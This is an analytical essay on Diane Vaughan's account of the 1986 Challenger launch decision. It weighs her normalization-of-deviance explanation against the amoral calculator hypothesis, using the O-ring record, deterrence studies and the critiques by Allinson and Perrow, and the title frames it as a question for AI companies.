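# Diane Vaughan's rejection of the amoral calculator hypothesis: the Challenger launch and AI companies

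## The claim that managers knowingly trade safety for gain

The amoral calculator hypothesis holds that organizations do harm because their managers break rules or accept harm when they calculate that the gain exceeds the expected cost. Many people explained the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the engineers and managers had followed NASA's rules and, over several years, had come to see a dangerous flaw as acceptable. Deliberate trade-offs and gradual acceptance call for different remedies, so anyone who worries about safety at companies building advanced AI has to decide which to expect there.

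### The accident

Challenger lifted off from Florida on the morning of January 28, 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. NASA, the US civil space agency, ran the shuttle program. Its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the solid rocket boosters, the two large rockets that help lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, designed and built them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), from an inquiry led by former Secretary of State William Rogers, says that in 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development. Thiokol still got the work, as its bid was the cheapest and the selection officials thought the technical criticisms were easy to correct.

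Thiokol shipped each booster by rail in segments, and crews stacked four of them at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint between segments to keep burning gas from escaping. As pressure builds inside the casing after ignition, the metal flexes and the gap the rings must fill widens by up to 0.029 inches, nearly all of it in the first 0.6 seconds. A ring squeezed flat in its groove must spring back fast enough to follow the gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and the Rogers Commission reported that a compressed ring at 75°F is five times more responsive than one at 30°F.

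The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), fifteen degrees below the next coldest launch, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Black smoke puffed from that joint less than a second after ignition. A flame appeared there at about 58 seconds, and the escaping gas weakened or pierced the external fuel tank. The Commission blamed a faulty design, too sensitive to temperature and to several other factors, including the wear of reuse. Flight history had already shown a link between cold and O-ring damage. The O-rings had heat damage after four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and after every launch below 61°F.

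### The explanation that prevailed

Thiokol's engineers tried to stop the launch the night before. They reviewed the record of damaged seals in a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and in Florida, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against flying with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, replied that he was appalled but said he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected to the data and the timing. By his own account, he thought Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch that might ground the shuttle until April.

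Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and the company came back on the line to recommend launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

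The warnings also did not reach the people who gave the final go-ahead. Neither Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA, nor Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the spent boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals a matter for his own level of management, and that his level had resolved it.

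In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a backup O-ring on an earlier flight, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal flag for a safety problem serious enough to justify not flying. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's procedures required project offices to tell the program manager's office about any such constraint, but according to the Rogers Commission, Marshall did not report this one.

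Managers seemed to have a clear motive for trading safety for gain. NASA had promised routine and economical access to space, and the shuttle could be economical only if it flew often. In 1985 NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the program, so much that technicians took 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed from other orbiters. UPI (1986) reported that June that the Commission had faulted managers for rushing the shuttle into a stage where the schedule came first.

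Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, later summarized the widely accepted account of the launch. In that account, Congress underfunded the shuttle, so the program needed income from commercial satellite launches, and more flights meant more income. Managers who understood this disregarded their own engineers and knowingly broke the rules about passing safety concerns upward. Some journalists went further, and *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, criticizes the early books for treating the episode as a set of "quasi-crimes."

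Parts of the Commission's own report complicate that story. The Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. It observed that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe the seal damage was critical. It also described confusion over the reporting rules, which NASA had cut back in 1983 and which were spread across many documents, with little agreement about which one applied when. The hypothesis requires that managers knew of the danger when they traded safety for gain, and these passages bear directly on whether they did. Mulloy's silence on the telephone is damning if he thought the seals might fail, but it was an ordinary working decision if he thought they would hold. Vaughan later argued that his silence broke no NASA rule.

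### The hypothesis as a rule

Vaughan takes the phrase "amoral calculator" from Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who in 1984 described three images of firms that break the law. The amoral calculator obeys only when it would lose more by disobeying. The political citizen is normally willing to comply but breaks rules that its managers regard as arbitrary or unreasonable. The incompetent organization intends to comply but fails because its managers misunderstand the rules or supervise badly. Each image suggests a different kind of regulator: a police officer for the calculator, a politician who can explain and bargain for the citizen, and a consultant for the incompetent organization. The Challenger case has details that fit each image. Mulloy's irritation at a new launch rule on the eve of a launch somewhat resembles the political citizen's attitude, and the scattered reporting requirements look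 like incompetence.

The calculator's reasoning fits on one line. Violate when

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of the violation, L is the size of the punishment in the same units, and p is the chance of punishment as the manager perceives it. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let B = 10 and L = 100. A manager who puts p at 0.2 expects to lose 20 and complies. A manager who puts p at 0.01 expects to lose only 1 and goes ahead. The switch comes at p = 0.1, where the two sides are equal. If the perceived chance of punishment stays at 0.01, the penalty has to rise above 1,000 before it changes anyone's mind. This is the logic of deterrence, which tries to prevent violations by making the expected punishment outweigh the gain.

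Vaughan notes that people also apply this model outside business, to universities that break recruiting rules to win games and to police departments that break the law to make arrests, since every organization competes for scarce resources of some kind. It can also be applied to NASA, a public agency that depends on Congress and on paying customers.

The hypothesis also covers losses other than legal punishment, and for Challenger those were larger. Early in the evening, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Going ahead would therefore have saved perhaps a few hours, or some months if 53°F became a standing limit. It risked seven lives, an orbiter and the flights that were supposed to follow. Even an entirely selfish manager who believed the engineers' warning would probably have waited. Launching was worth the risk only to someone who thought failure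 very unlikely, and it is hard to describe that person as knowingly trading lives for schedule. Pressure may well have made the low estimate attractive, but that is different from knowingly trading safety for gain.

### What the research had found by 1998

When Vaughan reviewed the research in 1998, she found that scholars had often invoked the hypothesis but seldom tested it. Studies of corporations had repeatedly found that violations rise with competition and economic strain. But those studies compare whole organizations, so they can't show what any manager was thinking. Violations could rise under strain because managers weigh the gains and choose to break the rules, or simply because strained organizations make more mistakes.

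Better support came from a few cases in which researchers had evidence of what executives were thinking. Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment quoted executives who said they had known, while they were colluding, that it was illegal and harmful. This is clear evidence that amoral calculators exist. But price-fixing requires an agreement, which competitors can't make without noticing, so the case is little help in judging how common amoral calculators are where harm can build up gradually.

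The other famous example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car struck it from behind. Vaughan's review cites the company's papers as a written calculation that weighed the cost of a redesign against the value of the lives lost without one. The best-known memo put the cost at $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million in all, and the benefit at $49.5 million, which included 180 deaths valued at about $200,000 each. If the memo is read as the record of a decision about the Pinto, it shows managers acting as amoral calculators.

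Scholars dispute whether the memo is such a record. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), pointed out that Ford had prepared it for the federal road safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The figures covered American cars and light trucks in general, and the price of a life came from the regulator. Matthew Lee and David Ermann, in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999), argued that ordinary routines at Ford and the norms of the car industry explain the Pinto better than any single decision to accept deaths for money. The memo also lacks the terms of the rule above, since it adds up costs to society and includes no penalty to Ford. It is decent evidence of how Ford argued with a regulator, but weak evidence of how anyone chose to build or keep selling the Pinto.

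Among the evidence against the claim, Peter Grabosky's finding is the closest to NASA's situation. In 1989 he analyzed 17 cases of misconduct by public sector organizations and found evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2. The cases are not a random sample, and people who weigh up a violation have good reason not to record their reasoning, so the true share could be higher. Still, if misconduct in public bodies normally resulted from calculation, we would expect to see evidence of it in more than 2 of the 17 cases.

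Vaughan also collected studies of whether the threat of punishment changes behavior, and most found little effect. Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper looked at companies that had offended before and found weak support for deterrence. David Weisburd and colleagues followed individual white-collar offenders for 126 months after prison and found no sign that prison had deterred them. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed managers and also found no support for deterrence. Raymond Paternoster and Simpson surveyed people about how they would act in invented scenarios and did find a deterrent effect in some situations.

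These results are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they appear. A manager who puts the chance of punishment at 0.01 will ignore a penalty of 100 and look undeterred, even while calculating exactly as the rule says. Weak deterrence is a problem for regulators whatever its cause, but it distinguishes calculators from other managers only if the researcher also knows how likely the managers thought punishment was. Vaughan objects to the surveys for a different reason. Respondents learn from the survey that the act is a violation and what its costs and benefits are, which people in real workplaces are seldom told. The surveys therefore assume that managers knowingly weigh a violation, which is the point in dispute.

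Research on how managers handle risk is more evidence against the rule. James March and Zur Shapira found in 1987 that managers attend to a few key values rather than weighing all the possible outcomes, and that they have trouble putting numbers on the costs and benefits of a course of action. Other work that Vaughan cites describes decisions in organizations as mostly following established rules and routines. Vaughan grants that many decisions to violate rules may fit the model, but she objects that almost nobody had watched one being made. Researchers had relied on what people said afterward, when they had reasons to defend themselves or to blame others. The Challenger inquiry left more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents in the National Archives. These are better evidence because many were written while the engineers were still deciding what the damaged seals meant.

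## How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, says she began her research expecting to find misconduct. She had been comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and wanted to add a large organization that was not a business. NASA seemed ideal because the Rogers Commission had reported schedule pressure and broken rules. She picked the three most controversial alleged violations and checked them against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month, she found that all three actions had followed the rules, and she rejected her hypothesis.

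The commissioners took "waiving" the launch constraint to mean ignoring it. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document allowing an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review, and that the purpose of a constraint was to force that review. The phrase "acceptable risk" also misled people. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was astonished to see it on the booster charts and compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle and traced it to a NASA document written before the first flight. According to that document, an experimental vehicle would always carry some remaining danger, and engineers had to decide before each launch whether they could accept it.

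Vaughan argues convincingly that Mulloy used a recognized procedure, but it is less clear that he met its standard. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, which the Rogers Commission quoted, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy testified that he asked whether the latest damage was within earlier experience, which is an easier test. The waivers also do not resolve the Commission's complaint that Marshall never reported the constraint to the program manager's office.

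After abandoning her first hypothesis, Vaughan reconstructed, in order, every major decision about the boosters from 1977 to the launch in January 1986. She had an archive of NASA documents, which in 2004 she put at over 122,000 pages, not 200,000. She also had transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified in public. She put off her own interviews with the five central NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask questions that the Commission had not. For each decision, she compared what people said afterward with what they had written at the time. This reduces the problem of hindsight, although the engineering charts may omit reasons that people were unwilling to sign.

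### Five years of damage

Vaughan found the same sequence of decisions launch after launch. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found damage they had not predicted. They treated it as a possible danger, then ran tests and calculations until they had a cause and an estimate of how bad the damage could get. If the estimate was within what the seal could survive, they classed the problem as an acceptable risk and recommended flying. A successful flight then became a precedent for the next decision, and when worse damage turned up, the work group repeated the process from the new baseline. The engineers could not watch the rings in flight, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes, so they had to wait for the boosters to come back.

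In 1977, before the shuttle first flew, a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although the design assumed that it would tighten. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, recommended a redesign. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the program settled on larger rings and thicker metal shims. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second O-ring was not a reliable backup once the joint had flexed, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters approved in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The managers involved told the Rogers Commission that they still expected the second ring to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly.

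The table follows the Commission's flight history. Field joints are those that crews assembled at the launch site, and the nozzle joint connects the rocket casing to the exhaust nozzle.

| Flight | Damage found afterward | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in a field joint | The top-level review before the next flight, in March 1982, did not hear of the damage; in mid-1982 Thiokol, which suspected holes in the insulating putty, began testing how crews applied it |
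| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Calculations put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable"; the top-level review cited brief exposure and a backup ring |
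| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | Thiokol found the damage in late June, after the next shuttle had flown; engineers blamed a leak check too weak to expose a bad ring, and raised its pressure |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints; erosion in a nozzle joint | The top-level review before the next flight did not discuss it |

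The decision after 41-B did the most to make erosion normal. The damaged ring in the field joint had lost at most about 0.05 inches. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove no more than 0.090 inches, and the test ring with 0.095 inches missing had held at roughly three times the booster's working pressure. The margin between the calculated worst case and the tested limit was 0.005 inches, or about 5 percent. NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." After that, the engineers could treat any erosion of less than 0.090 inches as confirming the prediction.

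The 51-B nozzle ring then eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this result should have made him doubt the calculations for the field joints too. Mulloy answered that the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and that this one had probably been faulty from the start. His explanation may have been correct, but it saved the limit by restricting the cases it covered, and probably no damage short of the loss of a shuttle would have forced the work group to abandon it.

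The stronger leak check also made damage more likely. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that shielded them. Gas then shot through those holes at ignition. The share of flights with damage or heating in a nozzle joint rose from 12 percent at the lowest test pressure to 88 percent at the highest. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer both testified that they knew the test could do this. They accepted more frequent burns in return for better proof that the ring could seal, which makes sense only if they thought the burns were minor.

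### Why the warnings looked weak

Vaughan describes the signals that reached the work group as mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed because flights without seal damage followed flights with it. After the erosion of November 1981, inspectors found no more damage in a field joint for over two years. The cold-weather damage of January 1985 looked like a weak signal because Thiokol linked it to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which seemed unlikely to happen again soon. Later in 1985, the signals became routine because damage was so common that another case drew little attention.

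Vaughan also writes that most launches had no booster anomalies. That is true of the field joints, where the Commission's records show damage or heating on 7 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. Counting the nozzle joints as well, the total is 14 of 24, including eight of the nine flights in 1985. The work group saw problems on almost every flight that year, so "routine" describes it much better than "mixed."

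Some of the warnings were also blunter than Vaughan allows. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failure in a field joint would be a "catastrophe." Vaughan points out that the word was an official NASA category covering more than 700 other shuttle parts, and that readers there would not have found it alarming. But Boisjoly also mentioned "loss of human life" and described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as bureaucratic routine. Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's ignition system, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the Rogers Commission that he had not said so to the right people.

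Still, Boisjoly asked in his memo for a team to fix the joint but did not ask NASA to stop flying. He later told the Rogers Commission that tests of how the seal would behave in the first fraction of a second after ignition were his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. This supports Vaughan's claim that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had shared the earlier judgment that the boosters were safe enough.

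### Three causes

Vaughan calls the first cause the production of culture. The engineers and managers closest to the boosters assessed the risk, and over many decisions they built a shared belief that it was acceptable. Vaughan stresses that they expected problems, because the design was new and every reusable booster would come back with something to repair. Each incident seemed to have its own local cause and fix. This explains how the belief formed, but not why the group kept it as the damage got worse.

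Her second cause, the culture of production, is meant to answer that. It consists of wider beliefs, from the engineering profession and from NASA, that made continuing to fly look like proper conduct. Vaughan identifies three demands on the work group:

- **Technical rigour.** In the Apollo years, NASA did most of its engineering itself and expected arguments to rest on numbers and tests.
- **Cost and schedule.** The Vietnam War strained the federal budget, and support for space exploration fell. To get the shuttle through Congress, NASA's leaders promised that this reusable "space bus" would largely pay for itself. An agency built for research now had to run something like a transport business.
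- **Procedure.** NASA gave much more of the work to contractors, which took a large new body of rules to coordinate. Many of its engineers moved from handling hardware to supervising contractors and filling in paperwork.

The three demands reinforced each other. Tests and calculations gave the work group numbers to support flying. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged the group from halting flights long enough to find out why the joint behaved as it did. Following every required step made the engineers more confident in their conclusion. Engineers are also trained to look for a design that is good enough within a budget, so they did not see a compromise between cost and safety as wrongdoing.

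Neither cause explains why people outside the group failed to step in. Vaughan attributes that to structural secrecy, the way division of labour, hierarchy and specialization hide information without anyone intending to hide it. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was designed to prevent this. Contractors and managers defended their assessments at four successive levels, and people from outside the work group were supposed to challenge them. But the reviewers depended on the work group for the engineering, so they could not easily discover what it had misunderstood.

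The review material also got shorter as it moved up the hierarchy. According to Vaughan, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level became two pages and ten minutes at the top. For example, after the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to the Shuttle Projects Office at Marshall that said low temperature had made gas leakage more likely. The Rogers Commission found that by the top-level review nine days later, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart called the risk acceptable partly because there was a backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped relying on the backup more than two years earlier.

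In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the request but that staff mistakenly logged the problem as closed, so the constraint did not come up when NASA reviewed Challenger.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion. The Commission thought it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but the briefing concluded that flying was safe. Headquarters officials had most of the facts, but they also accepted the work group's interpretation of them and let the flights continue.

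### The night before the launch

Vaughan left the teleconference of January 27, 1986 until last. She expected the decision to be a mistake, but when she assembled all the evidence about the call, she was surprised to find the same three causes. The call involved 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, and it came nearly two weeks after Flight Readiness Review had cleared Challenger to fly. The participants were therefore discussing whether the cold should change an existing judgment that the boosters were safe.

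Concern about the schedule affected the call before it began. Vaughan explains that Thiokol's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would start, so they set their own deadline. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors and contradictions. One of Boisjoly's charts was unchanged from the August briefing at headquarters, where it had helped to justify flying. Someone on the line also pointed out that gas had leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, and compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack and a warm one to a sponge. The others asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not.

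Thiokol did have one set of numbers, from bench tests in 1985. A squeezed ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. These results were worrying, but shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, so the tests did not show at what temperature the danger began.

NASA's managers routinely attacked weak engineering arguments, and Vaughan thinks they were harsher than usual because they were surprised by such a flawed case for an expensive delay. She argues that they were wrong to demand hard numbers, a standard that is sensible when engineers want to launch. When the people who know the hardware best want to stop in conditions nobody has tried, their judgment should be enough.

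Thiokol's private discussion followed the old pattern closely. Mason told the Rogers Commission that the managers accepted that a cold ring might move more slowly and let some gas through. They then recalled that a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed in tests, and treated this as enough margin. But according to Mulloy, those tests had taken place at ordinary temperatures, so they were poor evidence about a ring stiffened by cold.

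When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had made his case and that managers had the right to decide. Other people with relevant knowledge had stayed quiet all evening, either because they had not worked on the boosters recently or because they deferred to the presenters. There was no video link, and Thiokol had muted its line during the discussion. Vaughan found that, as a result, NASA's people did not know the engineers in Utah still objected, and those engineers did not know the other sites had expected a cancellation.

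Mulloy and Reinartz did know that at least one senior person at the contractor strongly opposed the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, was in the room with them and argued for a delay while his colleagues were off the line. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the flight. But Vaughan also found that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the call expecting further damage rather than a disaster.

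The most useful analysis did not exist that night. The participants compared the temperatures of flights that had suffered damage, and since those ran from 53°F to 75°F, temperature seemed to make little difference. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had been warm. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted every flight, and the link with cold stood out. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all 4 flights at 63°F or below and on 3 of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

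C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

or about 1 in 300. Vaughan believes that this chart would have stopped the launch. That is plausible, because it would have given the managers the kind of evidence they were asking for, and the engineers already had the data.

### What production pressure did

Vaughan says that production pressure affected engineers as well as managers, and that it acted "at a prerational level," before anyone consciously weighed one option against another. It made the engineers rush their charts and a long halt seem to need exceptional proof. In her account, nobody weighed an on-time launch against a serious chance of killing the crew, because years of approved flights had convinced the engineers and managers that the chance was very small. She holds the politicians and NASA leaders who made the original bargain partly responsible, though she does not think they intended harm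 either.

NASA's record of delays supports Vaughan's argument. The agency had postponed the Challenger launch three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times. It would have postponed few launches if schedule had simply outranked safety. Vaughan adds that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay.

Her interviews show how pressure could still affect what got attention. In 1992 a manager of the booster project at Marshall told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the seals. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." The project's chief engineer said that a redesign would take money and time, so it needed proof that the existing design was unsafe, and he could not recall anyone offering any. Both men were speaking six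 years after the accident and had reputations to protect. But the work group's charts from 1984 and 1985, written before the accident, show the same confidence in the seals.

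## Objections to Vaughan and the limits of punishment

Much of the argument over Vaughan's book comes from treating three of her claims as one: that NASA's managers broke no rule, that nobody intended harm, and that the people who approved the launch believed it was safe. Each could be true without the others, and only the claim about belief conflicts with the amoral calculator hypothesis.

### Rules, intentions and beliefs

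Vaughan writes that "no rules were violated" in the launch decisions about the boosters. The unreported launch constraint makes this doubtful, but even if it is true, managers could have made a knowing trade-off within NASA's rules. A manager who privately thought the seals might fail and kill a crew could still have followed the required procedure for signing a waiver.

The absence of intent to harm is also weak evidence against the amoral calculator hypothesis, because calculators seldom want the harm they risk. A car maker that leaves a weak fuel tank in place would prefer that no one burned. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at NASA or Thiokol wanted to hurt the crew, but the hypothesis depends on whether managers accepted a danger they recognized.

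Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 is the hardest evidence for Vaughan to explain. He told Lund that the company had mistakenly accepted flying "without fear of failure," and that the April damage to a nozzle joint had changed this. If a field joint behaved the same way, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. The memo supports Vaughan's account of the years before it, since Boisjoly described the earlier confidence as real, though wrong. But it also warned Lund, one of the four managers who later approved the launch, that a seal failure might kill people.

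The memo does not show what Lund concluded from it. The next month, Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, which suggests that its managers saw a design problem they could solve while the shuttle kept flying. The memo was also internal to Thiokol, so it is not evidence of what Mulloy or anyone else at NASA believed.

Vaughan adds that only one contractor engineer left the teleconference fearing a catastrophe, and that he had said nothing on the call. Boisjoly had argued at length, so he was not that engineer, and by her account even he expected damage but not a catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with his memo, unless he thought NASA would lose a shuttle eventually but probably not the next morning.

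The evidence of sincere belief is strong for the NASA managers, whose charts had shown the same confidence for years. It is weaker for Lund. The tests on cut rings gave him a reason to change his mind, but so did the wishes of a large customer. His reversal is the most likely case of a knowing trade-off that night.

### Allinson's case against "mistake"

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Allinson (1998) concedes that the managers may have been technically correct not to report the argument to their superiors, but he calls this a "monstrous justification". Senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about it, so Allinson thinks somebody should have gone outside the usual procedure.

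Most of Allinson's evidence concerns earlier decisions by people well above the work group. NASA's evaluators ranked Lockheed's booster design first, but the agency chose the design they ranked last. Allinson therefore objects to Vaughan's phrase "risky technology," on the grounds that NASA chose the risk. Vaughan can reply that engineers routinely trade cost against quality, and that the test showing the joint opening under pressure came four years after the contract. The choice shows that NASA gave price more weight than engineering rank, but not that anyone knowingly accepted a danger to the crew.

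The missing escape system is a better example. Earlier NASA spacecraft had launch escape systems. James Fletcher, who ran the agency in the 1970s, announced escape rockets for the shuttle, but NASA then dropped them to save weight. McDonnell Douglas had proposed a wire that would detect a leaking O-ring, cut the boosters' thrust and trigger the escape rockets. Vaughan held that nothing could have saved a crew while the boosters were firing. Allinson says that she relied on one astronaut's testimony, and that Challenger's cabin broke away and fell for two minutes and 45 seconds before hitting the sea at 207 miles an hour.

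Allinson believes that a parachute would have saved everyone, but one cabin surviving one breakup is not enough to prove that. Still, the officials who removed the rockets knowingly gave up some safety to save weight. They knew that crews would have no means of escape, but according to a history that Allinson quotes, they thought a booster failure was highly improbable.

Allinson takes much of his material on safety staff from Vaughan's own book. She wrote that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system," cut safety jobs and reduced testing. They also ignored a 1984 warning from NASA's outside safety panel that the shuttle was not yet an operational vehicle. Allinson says she cannot report all this and still call the disaster a mistake.

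Vaughan's 1998 article contains a reply. She writes that senior NASA officials, Congress and the administration "set up the tragedy" through political bargains, including one that let civilians fly to promote the agency, but that they intended no harm and thought these decisions normal. This answers a charge of malice, but it is less convincing against the charge that they knowingly accepted more risk, because people who cut safety staff to save money know what they are cutting. Vaughan's launch-by-launch record covers the work group, so it cannot show what the people above it believed.

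Nobody told the astronauts about the concerns over the O-rings, and a representative of the astronaut office said to the Rogers Commission that the office had not known of any. Vaughan could answer that hundreds of other parts were in the same official category, so the work group had no reason to single out the O-rings. That may explain the silence in 1985, but it does not excuse the silence on the night before the launch, when the contractor's engineers had recommended against flying. Even if the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, they still needed the crew's consent.

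Allinson is most persuasive on the burden of proof. Nobody can prove a flight is certain to fail, so asking the engineers for that proof guaranteed a launch. Vaughan wrote that the burden moved to the engineers because they had departed from their earlier position. Allinson answers that launching was the change from the status quo, so the people who wanted to launch had to show it was safe. Vaughan also thinks the engineers' judgment should have been enough, so the two disagree more about blame than about what should have happened.

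Allinson dislikes the word "mistake" because it suggests something trivial. He also objects to Vaughan's statement that the decision was unlikely to have come out differently, which seems to leave nobody with a choice. Vaughan is more careful in her later work *System Effects*, where she says that NASA could have prevented the loss because the problem had built up over years. Explaining why people misjudged a risk does not settle whether they should have judged it better.

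### What 24 safe flights could prove

Feynman gave good reasons to think NASA should have seen O-ring erosion as a sign of trouble. In a passage that Allinson quotes, he imagined a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The engineers could not claim a safety factor of three just because the bridge was still standing, since the beam was not supposed to crack at all. O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so NASA could not use the erosion to measure how much safety remained.

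NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 274 years of daily launches. Allinson reports that the assessors had converted words into numbers, so that "frequent" became 1 in 100 and "remote" became 1 in 100,000. Feynman estimated the chance at about 1 in 100, based on past performance.

The shuttle's record before Challenger's last flight could hardly distinguish between these estimates. If every flight has the same independent chance of failure p, the chance of 24 successes in a row is

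(1 − p)^24

With p at 1 in 100, this is about 79 percent. With p at 1 in 100,000, it is 99.98 percent. The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on management's estimate as on Feynman's. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 24 successes alone could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate near 12 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 299 clean flights, which would have taken 33 years at the 1985 rate. Even this calculation favors NASA, because it treats all flights as alike, and none of the 24 had launched in weather as cold as Challenger's. The shuttle program flew 135 missions in all and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68.

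The engineers Vaughan studied relied on tests and calculations as well as the shuttle's safe return from earlier flights. Tests and calculations are better evidence than a run of luck, but Vaughan says the engineers knew the boosters were working without understanding why they worked as they did.

The safe returns also did a lot to persuade people because, as Columbia Magazine explains, they made the engineers' repeated fixes seem to work. The Rogers Commission thought that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently "because they got away with it last time." Feynman's criticism counts more against the engineers' reasoning than against Vaughan's explanation of it, because people who are too reassured by past success can be badly wrong without knowingly trading safety for gain.

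### Power, crime and incentives

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems where one failure quickly causes others. Vaughan's book classed Challenger as one of these accidents, but Perrow did not. Perrow (1999), in *Normal accidents*, says that the launch decision was an exercise of organizational power over engineers who objected, and that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." He also complains that Vaughan gives too little weight to accounts critical of NASA, including those of Boisjoly and McDonald, and that people who had left the organization described the night of the decision quite differently.

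The complaint about witnesses is fair, because people who stay in an organization have reasons to defend it. Vaughan's documents from before the accident are less open to that bias, but they cannot settle what happened during the half hour when Thiokol was off the line. Power clearly played a part in the decision, since four managers could set aside the engineers' recommendation. Their authority explains why their judgment prevailed, but it doesn't show what they believed. Mason could still have thought that the tests on cut rings showed enough margin, even though he also had the rank to overrule Boisjoly.

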